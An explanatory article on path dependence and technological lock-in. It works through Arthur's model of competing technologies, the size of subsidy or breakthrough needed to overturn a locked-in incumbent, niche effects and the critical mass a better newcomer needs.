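# Can a Better Technology Overturn an Entrenched One After Losing the Adoption Race?

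## How a technology wins an adoption race and becomes locked in

Many technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. Where the effect is strong, buyers choose a technology partly because earlier buyers chose it, and a small early advantage can grow until the market reaches lock-in. Every new adopter then picks the same technology, including those who would prefer its rival if nobody else's choice mattered to them. The rival may stay locked out even if it is better. Whether it can recover after a breakthrough in performance depends largely on what put the incumbent ahead and how far ahead the incumbent is by then.

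Rails stand 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes. Douglas Puffert uses this gauge to introduce path dependence, the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes and not only on present conditions. He traces the gauge to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked with it before keeping it for the first modern railways. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, and an important minority in the late nineteenth century wanted a narrower one. The gauge has outlasted the original equipment because railways replace track and wheels at different times, and each new piece has to fit the old ones. New lines also need to connect with their neighbours.

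People often call it leapfrogging when a latecomer overtakes an incumbent, but the word more commonly refers to firms or countries. A firm leapfrogs when it passes an established rival, such as a monopolist with little reason to innovate while its old product still earns well. A country leapfrogs when it skips a stage, as countries with few landlines did by going straight to mobile phones. Either can happen without any locked-out technology coming back. Two firms may trade places while selling the same technology, and a country without landlines has no installed base of them (the units already in place) to hold it back. Below, A is the incumbent technology and B is the technology that has to come from behind, whoever makes or uses them.

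### Where the advantage of numbers comes from

Part of the gain arises on the producers' side. Engineers and operators learn from units in service, and the lessons go into later versions, a process the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called learning by using. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had accumulated experience in the air. Scale also lowers costs. Suppose that road and rail haulage both get cheaper per ton-mile as traffic grows. A well-timed lobbying effort or a new industrial region may then send freight to one of them, lowering its costs further, and different countries may come to rely on different modes simply because of such events.

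On the users' side, the main source of lock-in is the network effect, the part of a technology's value to one user that comes from other people using it. For example, a railway saves money on through traffic when its neighbours share its gauge. Complementary goods extend the effect to users who never deal with one another. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, retell Arthur's example of video recorders. One owner gains nothing directly from another across town, but once one format pulls far enough ahead, shops soon stock tapes only for that format. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, make the same point about the filling stations and fuel logistics that grew up around the petrol car. They also describe a different effect that is easily confused with this one, in which people copy a popular choice because they take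 its popularity as a sign that it is good, even though the other users don't add to its value.

Some of these sources are harder for a challenger to overcome than others. A sufficiently new design can make years of accumulated engineering experience irrelevant, but it doesn't by itself remove the advantage A gets from its existing shops, filling stations and users.

Paul David, the economic historian who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, named two conditions besides increasing returns: parts of a system that have to fit together, and investments that owners cannot easily undo. Both make it expensive for existing users to switch. This expense matters a good deal for railways, but lock-in does not require it, since in Arthur's model nobody switches and the market still locks in.

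### Arthur's model of the race

Economists had known since Alfred Marshall, a century earlier, that increasing returns could give one competitor the whole market. Standard theory could list the possible end states but could not predict which one would occur. The economist W. Brian Arthur came to the problem through physics and molecular biology, where chance events can settle which of several stable states a system reaches. Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls deciding that economists should treat the choice between end states in the same way, as something that happens over time and partly by chance. His 1983 working paper follows buyers one by one, with chance determining the order in which they arrive. The *Economic Journal* published the model six years and four submissions later, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and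 Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Every buyer in the model starts with an obsolete machine. When it wears out, the buyer must immediately choose A or B and keep it permanently. Later improvements don't apply to machines already sold. Buyers know exactly what each technology offers when they choose, and they ignore what later buyers might do. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to influence which one wins.

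Buyers come in two types, R and S, in equal numbers. Each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR and bR are the payoffs an R buyer would get from A and B if nobody else had bought anything, and aS and bS are the same payoffs for an S buyer. R buyers naturally prefer A, so aR is larger than bR, and S buyers naturally prefer B, so bS is larger than aS. The numbers of earlier buyers of A and B are nA and nB. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds r to an R buyer's payoff from it and s to an S buyer's. Returns to adoption increase when r and s are positive.

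Chance enters through the dates on which old machines wear out. To an outside observer who knows every payoff in the table but not those dates, the queue of buyers looks like a series of coin tosses, with R and S equally likely. Arthur calls such things "historical small events", meaning events or conditions outside the observer's knowledge. They need not be inherently random.

Now let d be A's lead, nA minus nB. An S buyer chooses A when the crowd outweighs the buyer's own taste:

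aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB

Collecting terms turns this into a condition on the lead alone:

d > (bS − aS)/s

The same steps for an R buyer who abandons A in favour of B give

d < −(aR − bR)/r

While the lead d lies between these two values, each buyer follows personal taste. An R buyer chooses A and raises d by one, and an S buyer chooses B and lowers it by one, so d moves like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin on each toss. Once d passes the upper value, S buyers also choose A. Every sale then raises d and makes A more attractive, so d never falls back in the model. Below the lower value, the same happens in B's favour. The two values are therefore absorbing barriers, and because a random walk between two such barriers is certain to reach one eventually, one technology must take the whole of the later market.

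Each barrier, the lead at which a technology becomes locked in, equals the strength of a buyer's private taste divided by the value of one more fellow user. It therefore grows with stronger tastes and shrinks with stronger network effects. The barrier is a number of buyers rather than a market share, so a lead that locks in a market of 500 buyers also locks in a market of 50,000.

### The chance that A wins

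A fair bet leaves a gambler's expected winnings at zero. Each step of the lead between the barriers is a fair bet and the lead starts at zero, so its average value at the end of the race is also zero. Write U for the distance up to A's barrier, (bS − aS)/s, and L for the distance down to B's barrier, (aR − bR)/r. If A wins with probability p, the race ends at U with probability p and at −L with probability 1 − p, and therefore

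p·U − (1 − p)·L = 0

This gives p = L/(U + L). Putting the payoffs back in and multiplying top and bottom by r·s yields the formula in terms of preferences:

p = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

A is more likely to win when aR − bR is larger, meaning that R buyers, its natural supporters, prefer it more strongly. R and S buyers are equally common, but R buyers with a stronger preference keep choosing A for longer when it falls behind, which gives it more time to recover. If r and s are equal and R buyers prefer A twice as strongly as S buyers prefer B, A wins two races in three.

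### A worked example

Suppose that R buyers initially value A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, that S buyers have the opposite values, and that each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.01 to its value for everyone (r = s = 0.01). Calculating from the formulas above, an S buyer chooses A over B once A leads by more than 60 buyers (0.6/0.01). By symmetry, an R buyer chooses B over A once B leads by more than 60, and each technology wins half the time.

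The average length of the race can be calculated from the square of the lead. When the lead is d, the next buyer changes it to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chance, and the average of the two squares is d² + 1. So d² grows by one per sale on average. It equals 3,600 when the lead reaches 60 in either direction, so the race takes about 3,600 buyers on average. (At a lead of exactly 60 an S buyer is indifferent, and strict lock-in comes at 61. If indifferent buyers choose at random, the average rises by about forty buyers.) Individual races vary widely. About one in ten ends within 950 buyers and half end within about 2,700, but about one in ten is still open after 7,400.

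People notice a technology's dominance long after the race that caused it has ended. At the end of an average race, A has sold 1,830 units and B 1,770, or 50.8 per cent against 49.2. Most observers would call this market evenly divided, but every later buyer will choose A. After another 3,600 sales, A accounts for three quarters of all units ever sold, and by the time total sales reach 36,000, it accounts for about 95 per cent.

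Puffert gives a version, adapted from Arthur's article, with much closer barriers. Each buyer initially gets 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions of either technology add 1 to its payoff. This puts the barriers at a lead of 20, a third of the previous distance, so a race takes about 400 buyers on average, a ninth of the previous number.

All of this assumes that R and S buyers are equally common. Arthur notes that the same qualitative results hold for unequal numbers, with the walk drifting to one side. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on computer models, gives the standard formula for that case. If ρ is the number of S buyers per R buyer,

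p = (1 − ρ^L) / (1 − ρ^(U+L))

Even a small drift can strongly affect which technology wins. With barriers at 60, A wins about 92 per cent of races if 51 buyers in 100 naturally prefer it, and about 99 per cent if 52 do. With barriers at 20, A wins only about 69 per cent of races when 51 in 100 prefer it. So the order of arrival decides the race when tastes divide almost exactly in half, or when network effects are strong enough to bring the barriers close together. When tastes lean even slightly to one side and the barriers are far apart, the technology that more buyers naturally prefer nearly always wins and becomes locked in.

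### Constant and diminishing returns

Increasing returns make the end state depend on chance. If r and s are zero, the barriers disappear, and R buyers always take A while S buyers always take B. The lead still wanders, typically by about the square root of the number of buyers, or about 60 after 3,600 sales and about 1,000 after a million. But it shrinks towards zero as a fraction of all sales, so the market settles at half and half.

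If r and s are negative, the barriers return, but they now limit the lead instead of locking it in. At r = s = −0.01, an R buyer who finds A more than 60 ahead chooses B, because A's popularity has made it worse or more expensive. Neither technology's lead can go far past 60, so the shares again converge on one half. Hydroelectric power works this way, since builders use the best dam sites first and each later site costs more. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, where good sites are limited, so hydropower and petroleum share the market.

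Increasing returns do not guarantee lock-in if payoffs stop rising in step with adoption. The barriers can then shift as the market grows, and if they move outward fast enough, one technology's lead may never reach them. In Arthur's example, learning eventually runs out for both technologies. The market then behaves much as it does under constant returns, and both can survive. Strong differences between buyers can also keep a market divided. In cotton spinning, the ring frame and the older mule coexisted until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different cotton.

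### Arthur's four properties

Arthur compared the three cases on four properties. A market is efficient, in his sense, if the units buyers passed over would at no stage have had higher payoffs than the units they adopted. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoffs, starting at any stage, can still change how many people choose it. It is predictable if an observer who knows all the payoffs can forecast market shares ever more accurately as sales accumulate. It is ergodic if different sequences of small events eventually lead to the same market shares.

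| Returns to adoption | Always efficient | Always flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

The efficiency column needs care because the race between R and S buyers often has no better technology to miss. Each type has its own favourite, so either outcome disappoints one of them. Arthur's 1989 article shows a clear loss using a market in which all buyers are alike. In the table that Puffert reproduces, A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. If the first 30 buyers had chosen B, it would give the next buyer 13, the same as A does at that point. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19 and B's would have been 31. The total payoff is higher in an all-B market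 than in an all-A market after about 60 adopters. No buyer makes a mistake, but the first thirty or so would have had to accept less so that later ones could have more, and the model has no way for later buyers to compensate them.

Arthur thought that something like this might have happened to the steam car. Petrol cars in North America seem to have gained their edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then moved to petrol, and their production runs increased its lead. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study as evidence that steam had been worth developing. It found that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. This suggests the two were roughly equal in theory, and Arthur urges caution about engineering claims.

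The worked example is unpredictable only in the sense that an observer cannot forecast the final market shares. The observer can be sure that one technology will take over, and can state the odds, but A's share could end up near either zero or one. This is because the process is non-ergodic, meaning that two markets with identical buyers and technologies can end in opposite states if the buyers arrive in a different order. Some orders, such as strict alternation between R and S, would keep the market divided forever, but their combined probability is zero.

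Historians of technology tend to look for reasons the winner was superior. This is sensible under constant or diminishing returns. Under increasing returns, victory is weak evidence of merit, because adoption itself produces part of the superiority that historians later find. This does not mean that the loser was better.

### Why small subsidies fail and large ones take the whole market

Inflexibility matters most for attempts to rescue B. In the worked example, when A leads by 500, an S buyer, who by nature prefers B, gets 0.01 × 500 − 0.6, or 4.4, more from A than from B. An R buyer gets 5.6 more. If the government offers a subsidy of 1 to anyone who chooses B, the S buyer still chooses A, and the gap for the next S buyer rises to 4.41. A subsidy above 5.6 leads every buyer to choose B. A's lead then falls by one with each sale, and once B is more than 60 ahead, the government can withdraw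 the subsidy because B has locked in.

In the narrow range between those amounts, S buyers take the subsidised B while R buyers stay with A. A government might want such a balance between, say, road and rail, but it does not last. With a subsidy of 5, the lead resumes its random walk between new barriers at 440 and 560, and eventually crosses one of them by chance. Arthur therefore remarks that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance "pushes policy onto a razor-edge". A jump in B's own performance enters the same inequalities as a subsidy, but nobody has to pay for it on each sale.

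The subsidy needed to lock in B depends heavily on when it begins. Suppose the government always pays just enough to win the next buyer for B, whatever that buyer's type, and stops once B has locked in. In the worked example, the total subsidy is about 18 units of payoff if it starts from a lead of zero, and about 1,570 if it starts from a lead of 500. The cost grows roughly with the square of the distance the lead has to move, because a longer distance means more buyers to win over and a larger payment to each.

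Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to steer adoption toward it at the outset. He recognised that they would seldom have one, because the eventual returns to a young technology are hard to ascertain, and he cited the disagreement among informed people over solar energy subsidies. Supporting many infant technologies at once is also expensive. He considered rewarding the first adopters instead, through limited rights to compensation from later users. But latecomers can easily get round a right that covers one narrow variant, while a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourages anyone else from exploring that technology.

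## What happens when the losing technology makes a breakthrough

A large enough subsidy can win the market for B after A has locked in, and so can a large enough improvement in B itself. The improvement needed depends on how many more people have bought A than B by the time it arrives. In *Competing Technologies*, first published in 1997, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) simulated Arthur's model and made B ten times as valuable to every buyer after A had locked in. They saw no effect and concluded that lock-in prevents a superior technology from leapfrogging "after the fact". The model's arithmetic supports only the narrower conclusion that this improvement was too small to overcome A's lead by then, and that it would have succeeded if it had come earlier.

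### The simulation

The buyers start with the same tastes and network effects as in the worked example above. The results of ten runs of 10,000 buyers matched Arthur's theory, although some runs ended before lock-in.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then let B improve once buyers had bought more than 2,000 units, two thirds of them A. They reasoned that a market of this size might tempt B's suppliers to invest in recapturing it. The breakthrough changes only what buyers get from the product itself, such as its performance for the price. Any network effect comes only once people start buying B. When the first breakthrough failed, the researchers tried a larger one, changing every value by a further factor of ten.

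| | Before | First breakthrough | Larger breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| R buyer's value for A | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| R buyer's value for B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 |
| R buyer's performance gap | −0.6 | 1.92 | 19.99 |
| S buyer's value for A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| S buyer's value for B | 0.8 | 8.0 | 80 |
| S buyer's performance gap | 0.6 | 7.98 | 80.00 |

The performance gap is how much better B is than A for a given buyer, ignoring network effects. After the first breakthrough, even R buyers, who naturally favor A, think B is the better product. Yet the paper reports that the lock-ins were "never" affected, and the market-share curves looked like those of the original runs.

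The larger breakthrough did reverse the lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar call this a "lock-out", though the term more naturally describes B's earlier position. In a market of 20,000 buyers, they also saw B recover without taking over, as the market shares moved back towards one half.

### Why the first breakthrough failed

Write c for the value of one more fellow user, 0.01 in these runs, and G for a buyer's performance gap. In these terms, the earlier condition on the lead means that the buyer chooses B when

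G > c·d

where d is A's lead, as before. Everything in the simulation follows from this inequality.

At the earliest moment the breakthrough can come, A has sold 1,334 units and B 667. A's lead of 667 units is worth 6.67 to any buyer. An R buyer gets 13.42 from A (0.08 from the product and 13.34 from its users) and 8.67 from B, so R buyers stay with A. An S buyer gets 13.36 from A and 14.67 from B, so S buyers return to B. R buyers return to B only if A's lead is below 192, and S buyers only if it is below 798. Since the lead is never less than 667 when the breakthrough comes, R buyers never return.

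Whether S buyers do depends on when A locked in. After lock-in A wins every sale, so an early lock-in gives it time to build a long lead before the market reaches 2,000. After a late lock-in, A takes longer to reach two thirds of all sales, and by then the market is larger and so is the lead. Calculating from the published values gives these cases:

| Lock-in at buyer | Breakthrough at buyer | A's lead at that point | Worth of the lead | After the first breakthrough | After the larger breakthrough |
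|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,060 | 10.6 | A keeps every sale | B takes over |
| 1,400 | 2,010 | 670 | 6.7 | Both sell | B takes over |
| 2,800 | 4,110 | 1,370 | 13.7 | A keeps every sale | B takes over |
| 5,000 | 7,410 | 2,470 | 24.7 | A keeps every sale | Both sell |

S buyers return after the first breakthrough only if lock-in came between roughly the 1,260th and the 1,655th buyer. About 9.7 per cent of lock-ins fall in that window, according to the standard formula for how long a random walk takes to leave an interval. "Never" is therefore slightly too strong, but the finding is not surprising, because someone who watched ten runs lock in to A would see none in that window about 36 per cent of the time.

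These exceptions usually don't help B for long. Once S buyers return to B while R buyers stay with A, A's lead resumes its random walk, now between 192 and 798. It starts near the upper end, so about nine times in ten it rises back above 798 and A locks in again. B wins the market after only about one in a hundred lock-ins.

With the larger breakthrough, R buyers switch to B if A's lead is below about 2,000, and S buyers switch if it is below about 8,000. In roughly two thirds of lock-ins, the lead is under 2,000 when the breakthrough comes, and every buyer switches at once. In nearly all the rest, the lead is between 2,000 and 8,000, so S buyers choose B while R buyers stay with A. These are the late lock-ins, and they account for the in-between course. If A locked in at buyer 5,000, its share of all units sold falls from 67 per cent at the breakthrough to about 56 per cent after 20,000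 sales, because its lead stays near 2,470 while the market grows. Leydesdorff (2000), in *The triple helix*, notes that the rightmost curve on the graph, the latest, is the one that returns to an even balance.

The size of the lead determines the outcome. Leydesdorff explains the return to sharing by the size of the market, which matters because a small market ends before a late lock-in can build a lead of more than 2,000. The sharing is also temporary. From a lead of 2,470, the market takes about 2.6 million further buyers on average to lock in again, and about nine times in ten it locks in to B.

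These figures assume that the breakthrough runs matched their published description. The runs may have differed in some detail, such as when the program checked A's share, and the program Leydesdorff later printed was for the basic model. The same formula agrees with the original runs. It predicts that about 4 per cent of them would still be open after 10,000 buyers, and that more than half would be if c were 0.005. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar report that lock-in sometimes came after the end of a run in their main setting and often failed to appear when they halved the network effect.

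### What a tenfold improvement amounts to

Leydesdorff describes lock-ins as robust against changes in parameter values "by orders of magnitude". This makes the model sound more rigid than it is, because its payoffs are added together and ratios have no special meaning. The effect of an improvement depends on how many users it is worth. At 0.01 per user, B's original value to an R buyer equals that of 20 users, and its value after the first breakthrough equals that of 200. The tenfold gain is therefore worth 180 users, well short of the lead of 667. Cutting A's value by a factor of ten matters even less, because it reduces any buyer's payoff from A by at most 0.72, the equivalent of 72 users.

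A simulation with the same tenfold improvement but a network effect of 0.001 would have produced a different result, because the lead at the earliest breakthrough would be worth 0.67, less than either gap. Lock-in would also come much later, when the lead would usually be far longer. We can therefore infer little about real breakthroughs from this finding until someone measures both c and d.

Leydesdorff also concluded from the larger breakthrough that a reversal is unlikely but, when it happens, "fast and ordered". Leydesdorff compares the curves with a 1971 study in which John Fisher and Robert Pry examined 17 substitutions, including synthetic for natural fibres and one kind of furnace for another. Fisher and Pry found that each substitution, once begun, kept the same rate throughout, meaning that the ratio of new to old doubled at regular intervals. In the model, however, the doublings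 slow down if sales are steady. In the lock-in at buyer 2,800, for example, A has sold 2,740 units and B 1,370 when the larger breakthrough comes. B needs 1,370 more sales to draw level and another 2,740 to reach twice A's total, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The reversal is also more abrupt than Fisher and Pry's cases, because all buyers of one type switch on the same day.

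### Why delay raises the bar

After lock-in every sale adds one to A's lead, and so adds c to the gap B needs. With c at 0.01:

| A's lead | Sales since lock-in | Gap B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 40 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | about 940 | above 10 |
| 10,000 | about 9,940 | above 100 |

The whole market switches to B only if the buyers who gain least from it meet this threshold, but the two technologies share the market again if one type of buyer does.

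The first breakthrough would have won over both types of buyer if it had come within about 130 sales of lock-in, when the lead was still below 192. Within about 740 sales, it would have won over at least the S buyers. Requiring A to hold two thirds of a market of more than 2,000 before the breakthrough ruled out the first window and nearly all of the second. That condition is commercially plausible, since suppliers may not invest until they see a large market to recapture. But the longer they wait, the larger the improvement they need.

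B can clear the bar if it improves fast enough. If B's gap grows by a fixed amount with each sale of A, B catches up only if that amount exceeds c, the amount the bar rises per sale. If the gap grows by a fixed percentage, it eventually overtakes the bar. Suppose an R buyer's gap is 1.92 when A leads by 667 and then doubles with every 1,000 sales. R buyers return after about 4,800 more sales, by which time B has to be better by 55. But a technology that nobody buys can't improve through use, so this progress would have to come from laboratories or a neighbouring market.

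The subsidies that Arthur considered face the same growing obstacle, and the two breakthroughs in the simulation behave like the small subsidies that fail and the large ones that succeed. A breakthrough too small to overturn the lock-in can still reduce the subsidy needed to do so. In the lock-in at buyer 2,800, where A leads by 1,370, the government could pay each buyer just enough to persuade an R buyer to choose B, until nobody needs the payment. By the model's values, this would cost about 10,200 units of payoff without a breakthrough and about 6,900 after the first one. S buyers' much greater enthusiasm for the new B does not reduce that total, because the payment must be large enough to persuade R buyers.

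### Buyers who differ by degree

The basic simulation assumes two types of buyer with opposite tastes for simplicity, and some of the results depend on that assumption. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, rebuilt the simulation with the values that Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar had used, but replaced the two types with a continuous spread of preferences. Each buyer's value for A comes from a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of one sixth, and the value for B is one minus that number. Most buyers therefore have only a slight preference, which Roedenbeck and Nothnagel think is more realistic for products that serve the same purpose.

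Roedenbeck and Nothnagel discuss a technological leap but did not simulate one. They say that changing their model's coefficients could simulate leapfrogging, but that this "shows no new aspects" because any other external shock could have the same effect. For a bell curve of preferences, that dismissal seems too quick. Suppose that network effects stay as in Arthur's model and a breakthrough makes B better by 8 for everyone. Calculated from their distribution, the share of buyers who choose B is about 93 per cent when A leads by 750 buyers, 50 per cent at 800 and 7 per cent at 850. Below 800, most buyers choose B, so the lead shrinks and even more choose it. Above 800, the lead grows until almost no one chooses B. Both technologies sell side by side only while the lead is close to 800, so a market of mild preferences would tip one way or the other. The long period of sharing in the 20,000-buyer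 market thus needs two separate blocks of buyers whom the breakthrough affects very differently.

Their full model puts a latecomer at an even greater disadvantage. It adds direct network effects, which grow with the number of possible links between users, so 400 users have 79,800 possible links and 100 users have 4,950. If 400 of the 500 buyers in one of their runs hold A, the published weights make A's network advantage about 80,000, while personal tastes range from about 0 to 1. Even a hundredfold improvement in the latecomer's product would make no noticeable difference. This result again comes from the scale of the network term, and they call the choice of coefficients one of the most difficult problems in the model.

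Roedenbeck and Nothnagel also switched off increasing returns after lock-in, and buyers went back to choosing by their own preferences. They conclude that lock-in lasts only while increasing returns continue. If c is zero in the inequality, any positive gap is enough.

### Niches and outside pressure

B can sometimes start in a niche where A's lead is smaller. Leydesdorff cites a 1994 stochastic model by Bruckner and colleagues, in which a new technology is very unlikely to displace a locked-in one unless it first finds a niche. The inequality may explain why, provided that buyers in the niche care mainly about which technology the others in the niche use. If A leads by 5,000 across the market but by only 50 within the niche, B needs a gap of 0.5 there instead of 50.

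Leydesdorff tried to represent a niche by adding two market segments to a model of two competing technologies. When buyers chose technology and segment independently, the market locked in to either a technology or a segment first and settled the other choice later. When each sale instead strengthened the relevant network effects by one part in a thousand, lock-in became stronger and settled on a single combination of technology and segment. Leydesdorff concludes that coupling a technology to a protected market reinforces lock-in.

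The simulation is a poor test of whether a niche can shelter B, though. The printed program counts A's users in both segments when it calculates a buyer's benefit from A, so B faces A's full lead wherever it sells. The small increases in the network effect also compound. After a thousand of them, both c and the gap B needs at any given lead are 2.7 times their original values. The niche would help B only if B started with a segment of its own, whose buyers ignored the rest of the market.

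*Technology and Culture* (Leydesdorff 2001) places simulated buyers on a grid of 320 by 200 points. Each buyer copies the majority of the four nearest neighbours, and compares payoffs as in Arthur's model only when the neighbours are evenly split. Islands of the losing technology are still visible inside the winner's territory after 250,000 choices. But they wear away at the edges, and eventually, for example after 500,000 choices, one technology covers the grid. To make the islands last, Leydesdorff had to add a form of learning in which a buyer who returns and chooses the same technology again becomes more attached to it. These runs contain no breakthrough, but they suggest that a losing technology with surviving islands has nearby customers who would notice an improvement, and that it has a limited time to use them before the islands disappear.

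Dolfsma and Leydesdorff generalize from the failed breakthrough, arguing that the market and the technology reinforce each other so strongly that a break-out needs a third force, such as political decision-making. Their equation multiplies together one selection term for each force. With two terms, the resulting curve has a single valley, where the technology stays. With three, it can also have a peak, from which a small disturbance may send the technology in either direction. The equation illustrates how an outside force might unsettle a market, but it can't show how strong that force must be because it doesn't include buyers, leads or performance gaps. In Arthur's model, a product improvement larger than c·d is enough without a third force, as the larger breakthrough showed.

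In *Competing Recombinant Technologies for Environmental Innovation*, Paolo Zeppini and Jeroen van den Bergh (2011) extend Arthur's model to investments in a dirty and a clean technology and ask, with environmental policy in mind, how an economy might leave the dirty one. Their main addition is recombinant innovation, in which a new technology combines elements of the existing two. The incumbent is then also a source of ideas for its replacement, a possibility that the breakthrough simulation leaves out.

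### When the incumbent's advantage stops growing

The rising bar depends on the strong assumption that each new user of A adds as much value as the one before, without limit. Some recent models drop this assumption and produce quite different results.

*On a Coupled Adoption-Opinion Framework for Competing Innovations* (2026) models a market in which people's opinions of two technologies and their adoption of them influence each other. It proves that both technologies stay in use in the long run, so neither can hold a monopoly. In its numerical experiments, quality and user experience mainly determine which one dominates, and equal support for both can favour the better one. In such a market, a breakthrough in the losing technology would not have to clear a threshold before anyone bought it.

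*A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) models people who can use the incumbent, the challenger or both. They adopt or abandon a technology according to how often they have met it within a limited period, and progress towards adoption lapses if nothing reinforces it. The model is meant to reproduce patterns of substitution that Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor had identified. In the pattern they call robust coexistence, the challenger makes early progress while the incumbent remains viable. In the illusion of resilience, the incumbent looks secure for a long time because an obstacle holds back the challenger, and substitution is rapid once the obstacle has gone. The incumbent in Arthur's market would also look secure before a sudden reversal, but its security is real and increases with every sale.

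The quality gap an entrenched technology can survive is most clearly limited when the network effect depends on its share of users instead of their number. In *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026), the payoff from a standard is its quality plus λ times its share of users, where λ is the strength of the network effect. If everyone uses A, each user gets A's quality plus λ, while the first person to switch to B gets only B's quality. A therefore survives only if B's quality exceeds A's by less than λ. If the gap is exactly λ, a tiny group of B users is enough to break the tie in B's favour.

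Once A has the whole market, waiting no longer increases the gap B needs. With λ at 10, B needs a gap above 10 whether A has 1,000 users or 10,000. In Arthur's model, the required gap keeps growing with A's lead. With c at 0.01, B needs a gap above 10 at a lead of 1,000 and above 100 at a lead of 10,000.

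## How many users a better newcomer needs before others follow

The incumbent's advantage also has a limit if machines wear out and their owners choose again, because only machines still in use add to it. If B's quality alone can't outweigh the incumbent's maximum advantage, B needs enough users to make it worthwhile for the rest to follow. Economists call this number its critical mass.

### A ceiling on the incumbent's advantage

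Suppose that only the latest 1,000 purchases count in the breakthrough simulation, because owners have scrapped everything older, and that each fellow user is still worth 0.01. A's advantage from its users is then at most 10, when all 1,000 purchases are of A. Based on the published payoffs, the first breakthrough would still fail at that point, because it makes B better by only 7.98 for S buyers and 1.92 for R buyers. The larger breakthrough makes B better by about 80 for S buyers and 20 for R buyers, so every buyer would choose B immediately, however long A had been dominant.

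The ceiling also helps a breakthrough that at first wins over only some buyers. If the first breakthrough comes 600 sales after A locked in, about 190 of the last 1,000 purchases are still of B. A's lead is then worth about 6.2, so S buyers return to B while R buyers stay with A. Without a ceiling, A would lock in again about three times in four. With the ceiling, A's 600 unopposed sales gradually drop out of the last 1,000 as new purchases, half of them of B, replace them. After about 800 more sales, B has two fifths of the last 1,000 purchases. A's lead is now worth less than 1.92, so the R buyers switch too.

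B can win the whole market even from a complete lock-in to A if it is better than A by more than 10 for half the buyers and somewhat better for the other half.

### The critical mass

The calculation is simpler when everyone values B's improvement equally. Let k be the value of a network that includes everybody, G the performance gap and x the share of people who use B. A user of B gets G + kx, and a user of A gets k(1 − x). B is the better choice when

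G + kx > k(1 − x)

which rearranges to

x > (1 − G/k)/2

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, use the same payoffs to study how long an innovation takes to spread. With k at 10, everyone gets 10 while they all use A, and the formula gives these results:

| Performance gap G | B's critical mass | Payoff to B's first user | Payoff to each user if all switch |
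|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 20% | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | zero | 10 | 20 |

In the first two rows, everyone would gain if all switched together, but anyone who switched alone would lose. Above the critical mass, B attracts more users until it has them all, and below it, B loses the users it has. If the products are equally good, the critical mass is half of all users.

After a reversal, this protection applies to the new winner. Suppose B takes over with a gap of 6 and A's makers then close the gap. B stays in place, because A would now need half the users before the rest switched back.

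The formula assumes that people care about the share of others who use a product. If they care about the number instead, k grows with the market, so B's advantage lowers the required share by less in a larger market. If each user adds 0.01 to a product's value for others, an advantage of 6 puts the critical mass 300 users below half the market. B then needs 200 users in a market of 1,000 and 4,700 in a market of 10,000.

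It also assumes that B has some value to a person who is its only user, which isn't true of a telephone, however well made. For products like this, it makes more sense to multiply quality by the number of users. If B is m times as good as A, people prefer B when m·x is greater than 1 − x, so the critical mass is 1/(1 + m). A product twice as good needs a third of the market and one nine times as good needs a tenth, but no improvement brings the figure down to zero. Cantner and Vannuccini quote a similar result by the economist Oz Shy, that consumers adopt an improved technology if they treat quality as a substitute for network size and reject it if they treat the two as complements.

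### Who moves first

Ulrich Witt, an evolutionary economist, objected that Arthur's race begins in a "virgin market", where neither technology has any users. New technologies rarely enter such a market. Arthur's buyers do own obsolete machines, but those machines add nothing to the value of A or B. In Witt (1997), *"Lock-in" vs. "critical masses"*, an entrant instead competes against an incumbent. As Cantner and Vannuccini summarise the argument, new technologies continually displace old ones, so permanent lock-in has no real-world counterpart, and an entrant that passes its critical mass can undo the incumbent's hold.

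Witt emphasizes the role of "diffusion agents", who get people to adopt the new technology together. In the example with a gap of 6 and 1,000 users, a diffusion agent needs slightly more than 200 people. If 201 switch together, each gets 8.01 and those who remain with A get 7.99, so the remaining users now have a reason to switch. But the 201 were getting 10 before they moved. They gain immediately only if more than 400 move at once, twice the critical mass. A smaller group has to believe that the others will follow, unless someone pays it to go first.

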